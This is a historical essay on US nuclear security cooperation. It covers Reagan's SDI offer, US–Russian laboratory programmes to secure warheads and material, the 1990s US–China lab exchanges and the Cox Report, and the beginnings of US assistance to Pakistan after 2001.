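Reagan very probably meant the offer. The June guidance was private, so he had no foreign audience to impress, and minutes summarised in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* show him still proposing "an international SDI" to his own advisers in early 1987. Wilson (2025) writes in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* that he was sceptical when he first read that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but that two decades in the records have convinced him. Even Gorbachev may have believed Reagan was sincere. Shultz recalled Gorbachev saying at Geneva, "I can see that you really mean what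 you say."

But Reagan could not have delivered the system alone. When he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff after Reykjavik to plan for a world without ballistic missiles, they took turns listing the drawbacks, and the army's chief put the cost of modernising ground forces in time at $180 billion. Sharing missile defence would have met at least as much resistance. Savranskaya and Blanton wonder what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted, leaving Washington to deliver despite a "probable firestorm" from its own military and foreign policy establishment. But Reagan never offered sharing by itself, and accepting his terms would have required Gorbachev to let SDI testing go ahead outside the laboratory.

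### Would a smaller offer have worked?

Reagan made a modest offer to open American missile defence laboratories to Soviet visitors. The visits could have started within months and required no new technology, but Gorbachev still refused, because visiting the laboratories would have meant accepting the research.

Selling the Soviet Union the equipment Gorbachev had named might have worked better than offering to share missile defence. American companies could do this kind of business there. In late 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Has Shopping List for Capitalists*, Combustion Engineering of Connecticut agreed to a $16 million joint venture that would use its instruments and software to raise the output of Soviet refineries. If Reagan had brought a deal like that to Reykjavik, Gorbachev would have lost his strongest retort, and the promise to share would have looked less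 absurd. But drilling equipment would not have eased Gorbachev's fear of a first strike, and his request was for a limit on testing.

Gorbachev made concessions without receiving any SDI technology. By 30 October 1986, less than three weeks after the summit, the Soviet leadership had a new position that would allow SDI tests in the air and on the ground, though still not in space, and was discussing whether and when to tell the Americans. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, although the dispute over SDI was still unresolved.

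## US–Russian laboratory cooperation on warheads and nuclear material

At the Washington summit of December 1987, the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed that each country would let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. Weapons scientists from the two countries met through these tests. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of them worked together to protect Russian warheads and nuclear material from theft. This cooperation lasted in various forms until 2014, and it is by far the largest case of one nuclear power helping another secure its weapons and material.

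Most of the first-hand testimony comes from *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume book by dozens of the scientists who took part. Its editor, Siegfried Hecker, directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and, as Physics Today's review of the book notes, was a central participant. One chapter, Hecker's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), records the memories of 22 Russians and Americans. Most of them were proud of the work and sorry that it ended, so it helps to read their accounts alongside the American government's audits.

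### The Joint Verification Experiment

A 1974 US–Soviet treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it by 1988, partly because Washington doubted it could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country set off one bomb at its own test site with both teams and their instruments present, so that they could compare measurement methods (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*). The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan four weeks later.

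One method of measuring the size of a nuclear explosion was to put a cable in a hole near the bomb and track how fast the shock wave crushed it. Soviet scientists realised that the cable might also pick up electrical signals that revealed something secret about the bomb. Evgeny Avrorin, from the weapons institute at Snezhinsk, told Hecker that at first they found it difficult even to state this worry without disclosing what they wanted to hide. The measurement did not need the high-frequency part of the signal, so the teams could filter it out without the Soviets having to explain what the Americans might have learned from it.

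According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, rather than the monitoring procedures. The treaty came into force in December 1990. By then American scientists had begun to visit Snezhinsk and Sarov, the closed cities where Russia designed its warheads. In February 1992 the heads of the American and Russian design laboratories visited each other, and the following month Mikhailov became Russia's first minister of atomic energy.

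### The danger after 1991

The Soviet Union left behind thousands of nuclear weapons, enough material for tens of thousands more, and tens of thousands of people with sensitive nuclear knowledge. Its nuclear security had relied on closed cities, armed guards and fear of the secret police. This worked less well in the 1990s, when many staff went months without pay and so had a reason to steal. Olga Vorontsova, of the Sarov institute, told Hecker that a terrorist on the inside had been "absolutely unthinkable in the Soviet Union".

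Many plants also did not know exactly how much material they had, because their books recorded what should have been there and staff seldom measured the material itself. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch institute near Moscow, carried home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. He took so little at a time that the thefts passed as normal processing losses. The police caught him by accident while arresting neighbours who had stolen batteries.

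Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory, so Russia also had to bring back the warheads, mostly by rail, and then dismantle thousands of them. A warhead on a train is easier to attack than one in a bunker, and a collision or fire could damage it.

In *Epilogue*, Hecker (2023) calls the state of the Russian nuclear complex in the 1990s the most dangerous situation in nuclear history. This places it above the Cuban missile crisis, but he is comparing different risks. By the 1990s, war between the superpowers had become much less likely, while the theft of a weapon, or the material for one, had become more likely.

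### Equipment for moving warheads

Congress created the Nunn–Lugar programme, formally called Cooperative Threat Reduction, at the end of 1991 to help the former Soviet states transport, store and dismantle their weapons safely. It mostly supplied equipment. When Mikhailov came to Washington that November, he was most interested in emergency response equipment and containers for plutonium.

In May 1992, American engineers at the Sandia laboratory showed a Russian delegation armoured blankets for protecting warheads. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* shows a Sandia engineer pointing to where the Kevlar had stopped a bullet. The United States also supplied railway cars and tools for emergency crews. Russia could use this equipment without telling the Americans much about its warheads.

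The plutonium containers raised more sensitive questions. They had to hold pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, so the American designers needed to know roughly how big a Russian pit was and how much heat it gave off. Rady Ilkaev of the Sarov institute, the main Russian contact, worked out which questions the designers needed answered and dismissed the rest.

### Fences, seals and inventories

Material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) covered plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials a thief would need to make a bomb. The laboratories began this work themselves. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Timeline* records that in June 1994 Hecker signed the first contracts with the institutes at Sarov and Snezhinsk and the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. The Department of Energy then agreed to pay for the work, and in 1995 Congress made the department responsible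 for the programme.

Protection meant fences, cameras and metal doors. For control, sites used badges that let only authorised staff into certain rooms, and seals that showed whether anyone had opened a container. For accounting, they used instruments to measure the material and databases to track it. A guard or a fence would probably not have stopped Smirnov, who was allowed in the building, but regular measurement might have. The programme later added training, help writing Russian regulations, and work on what officials called security culture, meaning whether staff take the rules seriously when nobody is watching.

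### Talking about the warheads themselves

The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) grew out of a Russian request. In December 1992, on the sidelines of a meeting at Los Alamos about a storage building, Russian specialists said they might run into problems dismantling warheads and that some cooperation could help. Paul White of Los Alamos passed this on to Washington, where many officials still thought of Russia as the enemy, and got no response.

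The laboratories went ahead with permission from the State and Energy departments but without a formal agreement. Roger Hagengruber, a vice-president of Sandia, set up a $1 million account from its weapons budget. In July 1993, six Americans went to Ekaterinburg for the first in a series of meetings, and about thirty Russian specialists greeted them with a cry of "Colleagues!" By the end of September, the laboratories had 40 projects under way with the Russians, worth an average of $12,500 each. Four symposia on warhead safety and security followed between October 1993 and March 1994, two in each country, according to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has since argued that such personal contact largely explains why the cooperation worked.

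The governments signed the WSSX agreement in December 1994. The text, *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994), allowed the two sides to exchange only unclassified information, in three subject areas:

- making warheads and their materials safer and more secure during dismantlement
- protecting warheads "through external means"
- assessing what was already public about warhead design, and recommending what governments should allow people to publish

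The words "external means" seem to have kept engineers away from devices built into a working warhead, such as the later coded locks. Either side could mark unclassified information as sensitive, and the other had to keep it from third parties. Vorontsova described three resulting classes of information: some that neither side would exchange under any condition, some only for American and Russian specialists, and some that anyone in the world could have.

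Advice given at a workshop in Sarov in June 2000 is an example of the middle class. High explosive sometimes sticks to other parts of an old warhead, and removing it is dangerous. Specialists from the Livermore laboratory explained how they dissolved it with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent. The Russians said that the United States "has given us a gift". This advice helped the recipient take warheads apart, whereas the negative guidance given to France helped it build better ones.

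Some of the other cooperation came closer to weapons work. Under a protocol signed in 1996, the laboratories did joint research in computing, materials and other sciences to help each country look after its warheads without testing them. The research had to stick to unclassified topics and avoid direct applications to warheads, according to slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023). The Russians also left a ministers' meeting believing that the United States would provide fast modern computers. American export rules prohibited this, and the Energy Department could not get the State and Commerce departments to give way. The issue caused friction for years. Reagan's officials had failed to resolve the same conflict between sharing and export controls.

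### TOBOS and the monitoring of warhead containers

In the late 1990s Sandia and its closest Russian counterpart, the Moscow institute VNIIA, worked on electronic systems for monitoring a warhead inside its container. These can raise an alarm without anyone opening the container or standing next to it. Sandia had developed a system called T-1, and Russian weapons institutes and commercial companies had designed another called AMIS. The engineers swapped systems, and VNIIA tested a T-1 in Moscow while Sandia tested an AMIS. According to Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA, both worked and did much the same job.

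Russia's military continued with AMIS, although taking the American system ready-made could have saved some effort. Suspicion was probably one reason. A monitor may stay beside a warhead for years at a secret location, and a Russian officer could not easily be sure that American electronics contained no hidden recorder or transmitter. The cables in 1988 had raised a similar worry. Russian companies could also repair a Russian system without American help.

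The next project, TOBOS, took AMIS from the laboratory to the military. The 12th Main Directorate of the Russian defence ministry, which has custody of the country's warheads, offered the use of a research centre in the north of St Petersburg. Specialists there tested versions of AMIS for storage sites, road vehicles and trains. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency also took part. As far as Sviridov knew, TOBOS was the only WSSX project in which both countries' military agencies, as well as their laboratories, actively participated.

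TOBOS is a Russian acronym for technologies to ensure the safety of dangerous systems, and it does not mention warheads. The engineers could also leave out information about weapon design, because a sensor can report that someone has moved or opened a container without it. Testing took place at a research centre, so the Americans did not need to visit a working warhead store. They got to know the monitoring equipment well, and the Russians got test results, American support and experience with a rival design. When the project ended, the Russian defence ministry began to introduce some of the technology at its own facilities.

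This arrangement gave the Americans little control over what happened next. They could judge whether AMIS worked in St Petersburg, but they could not tell how many Russian warheads it eventually protected.

### What the money bought

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the programmes repeatedly. Its last major review, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), reported that the Department of Energy had spent more than $1 billion on securing nuclear material in Russia. GAO's earlier *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reported that by 2006 the Energy and Defense departments together had spent over $2.2 billion at nuclear material and warhead sites in Russia and other countries.

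For years the Energy Department measured its progress by counting secured buildings, a number that could rise quickly without any improvement at the largest stores of nuclear material. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reported in 2000 that the department had identified 332 buildings in Russia and other former Soviet states that needed security systems and had finished work on 113. Most of the 113 held only small quantities, and together they contained about 50 tonnes of material. A year later the department was improving security for 192 tonnes, but it still could not reach several hundred tonnes more at the most sensitive sites because of Russian secrecy (GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 2001).

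By 2007 the US Department of Energy reported that it had "secured" 175 buildings and would secure 35 more by the end of 2008. GAO (2007) found that the department counted a building as secured after only limited upgrades, even when it planned to do much more there. GAO called the figure potentially misleading, and the department changed its measure.

None of these figures shows how many thefts the programmes prevented, because deterred thefts leave no record. Hecker writes in his epilogue that thieves took no Russian weapons and only minimal amounts of material. The claim about weapons is easier to believe, because warheads are much easier to count than material. GAO cites an estimate that Russia holds at least 617 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and notes that 25 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. An inventory accurate to one part in ten thousand could still miss 62 kilograms, enough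 for two bombs.

The Moscow Times (2013) lists police seizures of weapons-grade material in Georgia and Moldova in 2003, 2006, 2010 and 2011. None involved enough for a bomb. In many such cases the sellers claimed to be offering a sample of a larger stock, though smugglers have an obvious reason to exaggerate. The seizures prove that security failed somewhere, but they do not by themselves show which plant the material came from, or whether someone stole it before or after that plant got its new equipment.

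Russia's economy also recovered after 1998, staff got paid again, and the security service tightened its control over the closed cities. These changes would have reduced theft even without American help. The strongest argument for the programmes is that they closed obvious gaps in the years when the danger was greatest, which is also when American officials and laboratory staff say they concentrated on the worst weaknesses.

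### Objections and replies

Critics said that by paying for Russian security, the United States freed Russian money for weapons. This would have been a serious problem if Russia had been about to pay for that security itself, but in the 1990s it probably wasn't, since it could not pay its guards on time. American spending on securing nuclear material in Russia also averaged only about $50 million a year, and the railway cars and blankets the United States supplied had no other use.

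The objection has more force against the research contracts, because part of their purpose was to keep Russian weapons scientists in work. Hagengruber said that Sandia spent at least 80 per cent of its project money in Russia and wanted to help the scientists there keep their institutions and jobs. Yuri Barmakov, who ran VNIIA, told Hecker that even modest contracts were a great help in the early years. Lev Ryabev, a former deputy minister of atomic energy, said that joint research gave no practical solutions for warheads but had a positive effect on the Russian scientists who looked after them. The United States therefore helped to sustain the laboratories that maintain Russia's arsenal. Without that help, some of those scientists might have gone to work for other governments. During one visit to America, Ilkaev's delegation received a fax saying that officials had taken Russian weapons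 scientists off a plane apparently bound for North Korea.

Each side also suspected the other of spying. Russian security officials complained of "nuclear tourism", and the Russian government kept the programme out of major facilities in three closed cities that had made weapons material. Some suspicion was reasonable, since the visits inevitably taught the Americans a great deal about Russian laboratories and the people in them. But the early meetings seem to have reassured both countries' officials. Rodion Voznyuk of Snezhinsk said the meetings showed his institute's security staff that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. When the warhead designer Arkady Brish went to lecture at Sandia, Mikhailov told him he could explain broad approaches but not details. Hecker says neither side compromised its national security information, though he probably would not know about every case.

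The third worry was that Russia would let the equipment decay once the American money stopped. In 2007 the auditors said it was uncertain whether the equipment would be maintained in the long term. The Energy Department then rated each of 25 Russian sites on seven points, such as training, repairs and whether managers knew what the system cost to run. The number of high scores rose by about half and the number of low scores fell by about half between the ratings the auditors reported in 2010 and the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, but many sites still had low scores.

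Hagengruber complained that success attracted too much money and too many people. He said that companies and former officials exploited the work for personal gain, the government wasted money, and this encouraged the Russian security service to become harder to deal with. He was defending the laboratories' early, informal way of working, which he had funded, but several Russians also thought the programmes lost their focus.

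### How the cooperation ended

WSSX ended first. When the two governments renewed it in 2000, they added warhead dismantlement in wording that White called deliberately ambiguous. The laboratories used the agreement to study transparency, meaning ways for one country to confirm that the other was dismantling its warheads. An inspector has to learn something about a warhead to confirm this, so the work repeatedly touched on secret information. Greg Mann of Sandia said the Americans "took our eye off the ball" by loading the agreement with other projects. Voznyuk remembered officials telling his institute in 2003 not to sign new contracts.

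The agreement expired in June 2005. In 2006 the Americans proposed two extra documents, on intellectual property and liability, although the original text had dealt with both subjects, at least for exchanges of information. The legal arguments went on for years, and the remaining work wound down by 2009. It is hard to tell whether the legal disputes killed the agreement or neither government wanted it enough to overrule its lawyers.

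The work on nuclear material lasted longer. In June 2013 Russia let the main Nunn–Lugar agreement expire, and the two governments moved the remaining work to a different legal basis. In September they signed a new agreement on nuclear science. After Russia annexed Crimea in early 2014, Washington imposed sanctions and suspended scientific and nuclear energy cooperation, but said it was willing to continue the security work. Moscow welcomed joint science but was no longer interested in American help with guarding its own sites. Hecker writes that both parts were necessary, but each government treated the part the other wanted as a favour. In December 2014, at a ceremony near Sarov, Russia ended nearly all of the security work.

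Some of the joint work was unfinished when Russia ended cooperation. At one site, the Americans had been helping to install several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors, and could no longer check whether anyone had completed them. Another site lost a $1 million project to move its guards closer to what they were guarding, because Russia had not yet signed the contract. A few existing contracts ran to completion, and some sites kept up limited contact that involved no American money. Since the 2015 financial year, Congress has largely barred the Energy Department's nuclear security agency from funding new work in Russia. Matthew Bunn and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center report that political disputes continue to impede nuclear security cooperation in crucial areas.

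The equipment, the regulations and the staff trained by the programmes stayed in Russia. But the Russian government refused to let GAO's auditors interview its officials or site staff for their 2020 report, so the auditors relied on American officials and outside experts. Those experts thought that Russian sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders but were unlikely to be adequately protecting against their own employees.

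## The US–China laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

From the early 1980s, Chinese weapons scientists repeatedly asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs), and American officials refused each time. In the 1990s the American weapons laboratories did help China guard and measure its nuclear material. This work was much smaller than the parallel programme in Russia, and it ended in 1999 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

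### Why China wanted the locks

An early request came through Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, who visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. According to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Agnew took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. This argument was weak because the treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other countries get the bomb, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state, since China first tested a bomb in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. The Atomic Energy Act was a more serious obstacle, because it had been awkward to apply even to France, an ally, and China was not one.

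The request became more urgent after June 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. The army was divided, and one general refused to lead his troops into Beijing. Chinese scientists later told an American visitor that these divisions had shown the danger of someone taking control of nuclear weapons without authority, as Coll reported in *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (2001).

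In a 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his Los Alamos colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had focused on making warheads reliable and left safety mainly to strict handling rules. Such rules work as long as everyone obeys the same commander. If the army splits, the guards may obey the nearest general, and anyone holding a weapon without a lock can use it.

### Nine trips to China

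The American visitor, Danny Stillman, made nine trips to China between the spring of 1990 and the summer of 1999. According to *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman* (2001), he led the intelligence division at Los Alamos from 1978 to January 1992. In 1988 he took five Chinese scientists on a picnic in New Mexico and later learned that they all worked on nuclear weapons. He kept in touch and pressed for an invitation to China. He called his method ASKINT, a play on SIGINT (intelligence from intercepted signals), because he simply asked.

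He saw nearly all of China's secret weapons facilities, took photographs and collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists. After each trip he passed everything to American intelligence. The Americans also learned from the visits about the rock and the depth of the tunnels at the Chinese test site, which later helped them estimate the size of Chinese explosions more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

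Hecker writes that when five Americans visited Lop Nur in June 1990, their Chinese hosts knew that only two were full weapons scientists and that the other three worked in intelligence. Stillman thought the Chinese wanted to boast about what they had built and to bring the programme into the open. They may also have seen some deterrent value in the visits, because China had fewer than two dozen long-range missiles and an American who had seen the laboratories would be less likely to doubt that the warheads worked.

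The Chinese also asked for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. "Every trip, they asked for that," Stillman told Coll. They wanted older PALs, which would make Chinese bombs safer without endangering the security of American ones. Kurt Campbell, a Pentagon official under President Clinton, remembered a big debate in Washington about how far to help, and thought the Chinese were sincere. The United States declined, and by the mid-1990s China had turned to Russia. Hecker also suggested in his 1994 paper that Russia might already have helped with PALs, but neither account describes what the Russians supplied.

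### The visits of 1994

In February 1994 a Chinese delegation toured the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. It included General Qian Shaojun, from the military commission that oversaw the weapons programme, and Hu Side, who soon became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The delegation asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the American visits to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused.

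Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, went to China in March and again in October. He had just made his first visits to Russia's weapons institutes and wanted to know whether Chinese nuclear material was in similar danger. He did not find the turmoil he had expected, but safety and security practices at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the main civilian institute, were "lax or non-existent". He attributed this to years of isolation and lack of expertise, whereas the Russian problem had been economic collapse.

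Hecker also worried about the safety of China's warheads. As far as the Los Alamos scientists could tell, the warheads were not one-point safe, meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosive around the core might cause a nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack the newer explosives that are hard to set off by accident. The Chinese had shown interest in working on such problems, and Hecker recommended weapons safety as one of four subjects for cooperation, along with basic science, the protection of nuclear material and the conversion of military research to civilian use.

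Trust was limited even among the scientists. During the week Hecker's group spent at the academy's headquarters in Mianyang, the academy tested a warhead at Lop Nur without telling the visitors.

The State Department accepted much less than Hecker had proposed. In July 1994 one of its officials, Robert Einhorn, authorised contacts between the laboratories but suggested limiting them at first to arms control and nonproliferation. A committee from six parts of the government then supervised everything the laboratories did with China. Hecker had hoped for something like the informal early work in Russia. He says the laboratories instead lost the close ties they had built with the Chinese weapons scientists, because they could not follow up the research the two sides had discussed at Mianyang.

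### What the laboratories shared

The laboratories held their first workshops with the academy in the 1996 financial year to look for subjects to work on, and joint projects began in 1997. Prindle (1998), who managed the China programmes at Sandia, reports in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that the budget was far smaller than for Russia, the Americans sent no money to China, and each side had to contribute something to every project.

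The main project was a demonstration vault at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, near Beijing. The vault opened to Chinese officials for a week in the summer of 1998 to show how the parts of a security system work together. The Chinese provided the room, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it without opening the containers. The Americans provided intrusion sensors, accounting software and a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms. They also helped with personnel reliability, which is the screening and monitoring of people allowed near the material.

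At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, the Americans explained how their own weapons scientists help the government decide which exports to control. Eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend, and the American embassy considered the workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear programme. The two sides planned to go on to a system for tracking nuclear material in transit, starting in November 1998.

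The United States did not share PALs or environmental sensing devices, which prevent a fire or a fall from arming a warhead by requiring it to first go through the conditions of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a launch. The programme therefore covered the room around the material and the people who entered it, but nothing inside a warhead. The 1994 agreement with Russia had much the same limits.

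### Caution on both sides

The Americans feared that teaching China how PALs worked would also teach it how to defeat American ones. China partly addressed this concern by asking for old models, and it would have needed to obtain an American bomb before it could use the knowledge. But the old and new PALs came from the same laboratories, and an engineer who knows what one generation protects against can guess what the designers worried about in the next.

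Some critics objected to any exchange. Gary Schmitt, a former White House intelligence analyst, told Coll that scientists naturally want to share everything and cannot hold such talks without revealing what they know. He thought the United States had more to lose because its programme was ahead. Washington also worried about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea, so a device given to China might have reached those countries.

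The Chinese feared that the exchanges would expose their weapons secrets. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of the seismic signals from mining, so that each country could tell a mine blast from a nuclear test. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's test measurements, declined because the data might help outsiders work out the size of past Chinese tests. This fear was reasonable, given what the Americans had already learned about the tunnels from Stillman's visits. The presence of intelligence officers probably made the Chinese more cautious. They could use the officers to send a message to Washington, but would have been foolish to show them how a Chinese warhead was wired, which an engineer must know to fit a lock to it.

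The two sides also misunderstood basic terms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese scientist and an American could agree on the importance of nuclear *anquan* while one was thinking of accidents and the other of theft. "Safeguards" also had two meanings. American laboratories used it for a country's own measures against theft, but it is also the name for international inspections, which China's weapons academy did not want. A senior manager there told the Americans in May 1998 that the academy had to limit itself to protecting China's own material. By that summer, Prindle reports, the programme had produced a joint glossary of terms for protecting material, and the academy's scientists were still reviewing it.

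### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to include the nuclear weapons laboratories. It published a declassified report on 25 May 1999.

The committee reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. The most advanced was the W88, a small warhead for submarine-launched missiles. According to the committee, the stolen information put Chinese knowledge of warhead design "on a par with our own". Kan (2006) explains in *China*, a Congressional Research Service report on the affair, that much of the evidence came from someone who approached the CIA in 1995 with a secret Chinese document.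 The committee said Chinese intelligence had sent this person, for reasons nobody could establish.

The committee counted contact with laboratory scientists among China's methods of collecting secrets, along with espionage and reading what Americans published. But the workshops came after the suspected leaks of weapons data. Investigators suspected that the W88 information leaked between 1984 and 1988, and China allegedly obtained its neutron bomb data around 1980. A Livermore paper, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), says that elaborate controls governed the exchanges from the start.

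Scientific travel did carry risks. Peter Lee, an American physicist, admitted in 1997 that on a trip in 1985 he had told Chinese weapons scientists about classified laser research. In May 1997 he also lectured on sensitive radar work at the Beijing institute that does the academy's warhead calculations. Lee was not acting for the exchange programme, but his disclosures were the kind Schmitt had in mind.

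In December 1999 four scholars published a reply through Stanford University, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had long worked with Chinese colleagues, wrote the chapter on nuclear weapons. He called the claims of theft "largely unsupported" and said the committee had either exaggerated the damage or failed to specify it. He argued that if China deployed better warheads, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from spying, public information or China's own work. In a separate article, *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky complained that the committee had not tried to weigh the losses against the benefits of working with China.

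Nicholas Rostow, who had been a lawyer for the committee, answered that its important findings rested on classified evidence, and claimed to have found 50 factual errors in the Stanford essays. Outsiders could not check that evidence, but the intelligence agencies could, and their assessment in April 1999 was more restrained than the committee's report. They agreed that China had obtained warhead secrets by espionage and had probably speeded up its programme as a result. They did not know whether it had any blueprints, and had not yet seen signs of the secrets in the weapons China had deployed. An independent panel led by a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, agreed with them. It wanted a separate study of the risks of laboratory contacts, but warned against forgetting the value of those contacts for safety and for command and control.

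The Chinese government's public response was less careful. On 31 May 1999, it invited reporters to watch a man download details of American warheads from the internet, as Laris described in *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data* (1999). The demonstration proved only the undisputed point that some information was public.

Few people in Washington took the Jeremiah panel's advice. By then the government had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, as a suspected spy. It never charged him with espionage, and he spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. Government agencies and Congress discouraged contact with China, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with the laboratories for several years.

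Hu Side told Hecker in January 2004 that he wanted to resume the exchanges. General Qian, however, first wanted a letter from the Department of Energy saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the department's nuclear security agency, got the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The wording mattered to Qian because many Chinese people, who had known little about the weapons programme, had believed the Cox Report's claim that the programme's celebrated pioneers had copied their work from the Americans. Neither Bush's officials nor Obama's would sign such a letter.

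### Why the United States refused the locks

Politics clearly ended the programme and prevented its revival, but it explains the refusal to share PALs less well. After Tiananmen, few American politicians would have wanted to defend giving any nuclear device to the Chinese army. But officials had already refused Agnew in the early 1980s, when the two countries were running joint listening posts on the Soviet border. From 1994, the Clinton administration let the laboratories work with China's weapons designers on other subjects.

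Secrecy is a better explanation, because it fits both what the Americans shared and what they withheld. They were willing to discuss sensors and inventories, which reveal nothing about a warhead, but not devices that go inside one. They had treated France and Russia similarly. But secrecy does not explain why Washington could not have given China a general account of how coded locks work, as it had the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Campbell remembered a debate, so the answer was presumably not obvious to everyone.

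In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) puts more weight on working relationships. Building a good lock into a warhead takes tacit knowledge, and engineers will share it only if they trust each other to stay within the rules. American and Chinese weapons scientists never developed that trust. Joint projects with Russia began within months of the first meeting on warhead security, but those with China began three years after Einhorn's letter and had barely started when the Cox Report appeared.

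This accounts well for how little the programme achieved, but it is hard to separate from politics. The scientists had known each other since the 1970s and wanted to do more, but were stopped mostly by the supervising committee in Washington. Close relationships did not lead the Americans to share PALs with Russia either, although the Russians already had locks and so had less reason to ask. Secrecy was probably what kept the Americans from sharing locks, and better relationships might at most have produced some advice about them.

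### Later cooperation

The two governments continued to work together on civilian nuclear security. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve the protection of 11 facilities holding radioactive material. In 2011 the governments agreed to build a nuclear security training and research centre outside Beijing, and it opened on 18 March 2016. In late 2018 China helped remove highly enriched uranium from a reactor in Nigeria, putting it out of reach of the terrorist group Boko Haram, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

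Between 2014 and 2020, a Stanford group also studied nuclear terrorism with Chinese experts, many of them from the weapons academy's Beijing institute (Brandt and Hecker, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, 2023). Because this was a university project, it did not need the letter that Qian had demanded.

It is unclear how much of this reached the weapons sites. Hecker believes that security improved at all Chinese nuclear sites because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned, but he admits that the Americans lost their direct view of the military side in 1999. In 2014, Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, called for the laboratory exchanges to resume, beginning with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The exchanges did not resume. American and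 Chinese experts met unofficially at the Beijing centre in July 2026, and NTI (2026), the American nonprofit that helped to organise the meeting, said that rivalry between the two countries had derailed official work on nuclear security.

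## Assistance to Pakistan's nuclear security after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States secretly helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons and material from theft. The programme cost almost $100 million over six years and copied much of the earlier work in Russia. Many American nuclear experts also wanted to offer permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that China had asked for without success, but the government decided against it. Pakistan accepted fences and training but kept the Americans away from its weapons, and it still suspected that Washington wanted to seize them.

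### Fears before and after September 2001

Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after tests by India. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) reports that Washington then debated sharing security techniques. But the Clinton administration still hoped to make Pakistan give up the weapons, and helping to guard them would have looked like accepting them. *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan* (Squassoni, 2005) quotes Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, warning that any concession might tempt other countries to "blast their way into the ranks of the nuclear-weapons states".

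In the summer of 1999 India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Former Clinton officials say that the Pakistani military began preparing nuclear missiles, though a retired Pakistani brigadier, Feroz Khan, disputes this. That October General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the elected government. The next month, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (1999) argued that Washington's policy of sharing its safety technology only with its closest European allies had been very good at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but might increase the danger in the few countries that got them anyway.

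Musharraf reorganised the arsenal under a new military office, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), which had about 10,000 guards. Pakistani scientists had also begun talking to American scientists. Grotto and Hammer's *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan* describes a "Liaison Committee" that met in 2000 to help Pakistan create secure codes for its weapons.

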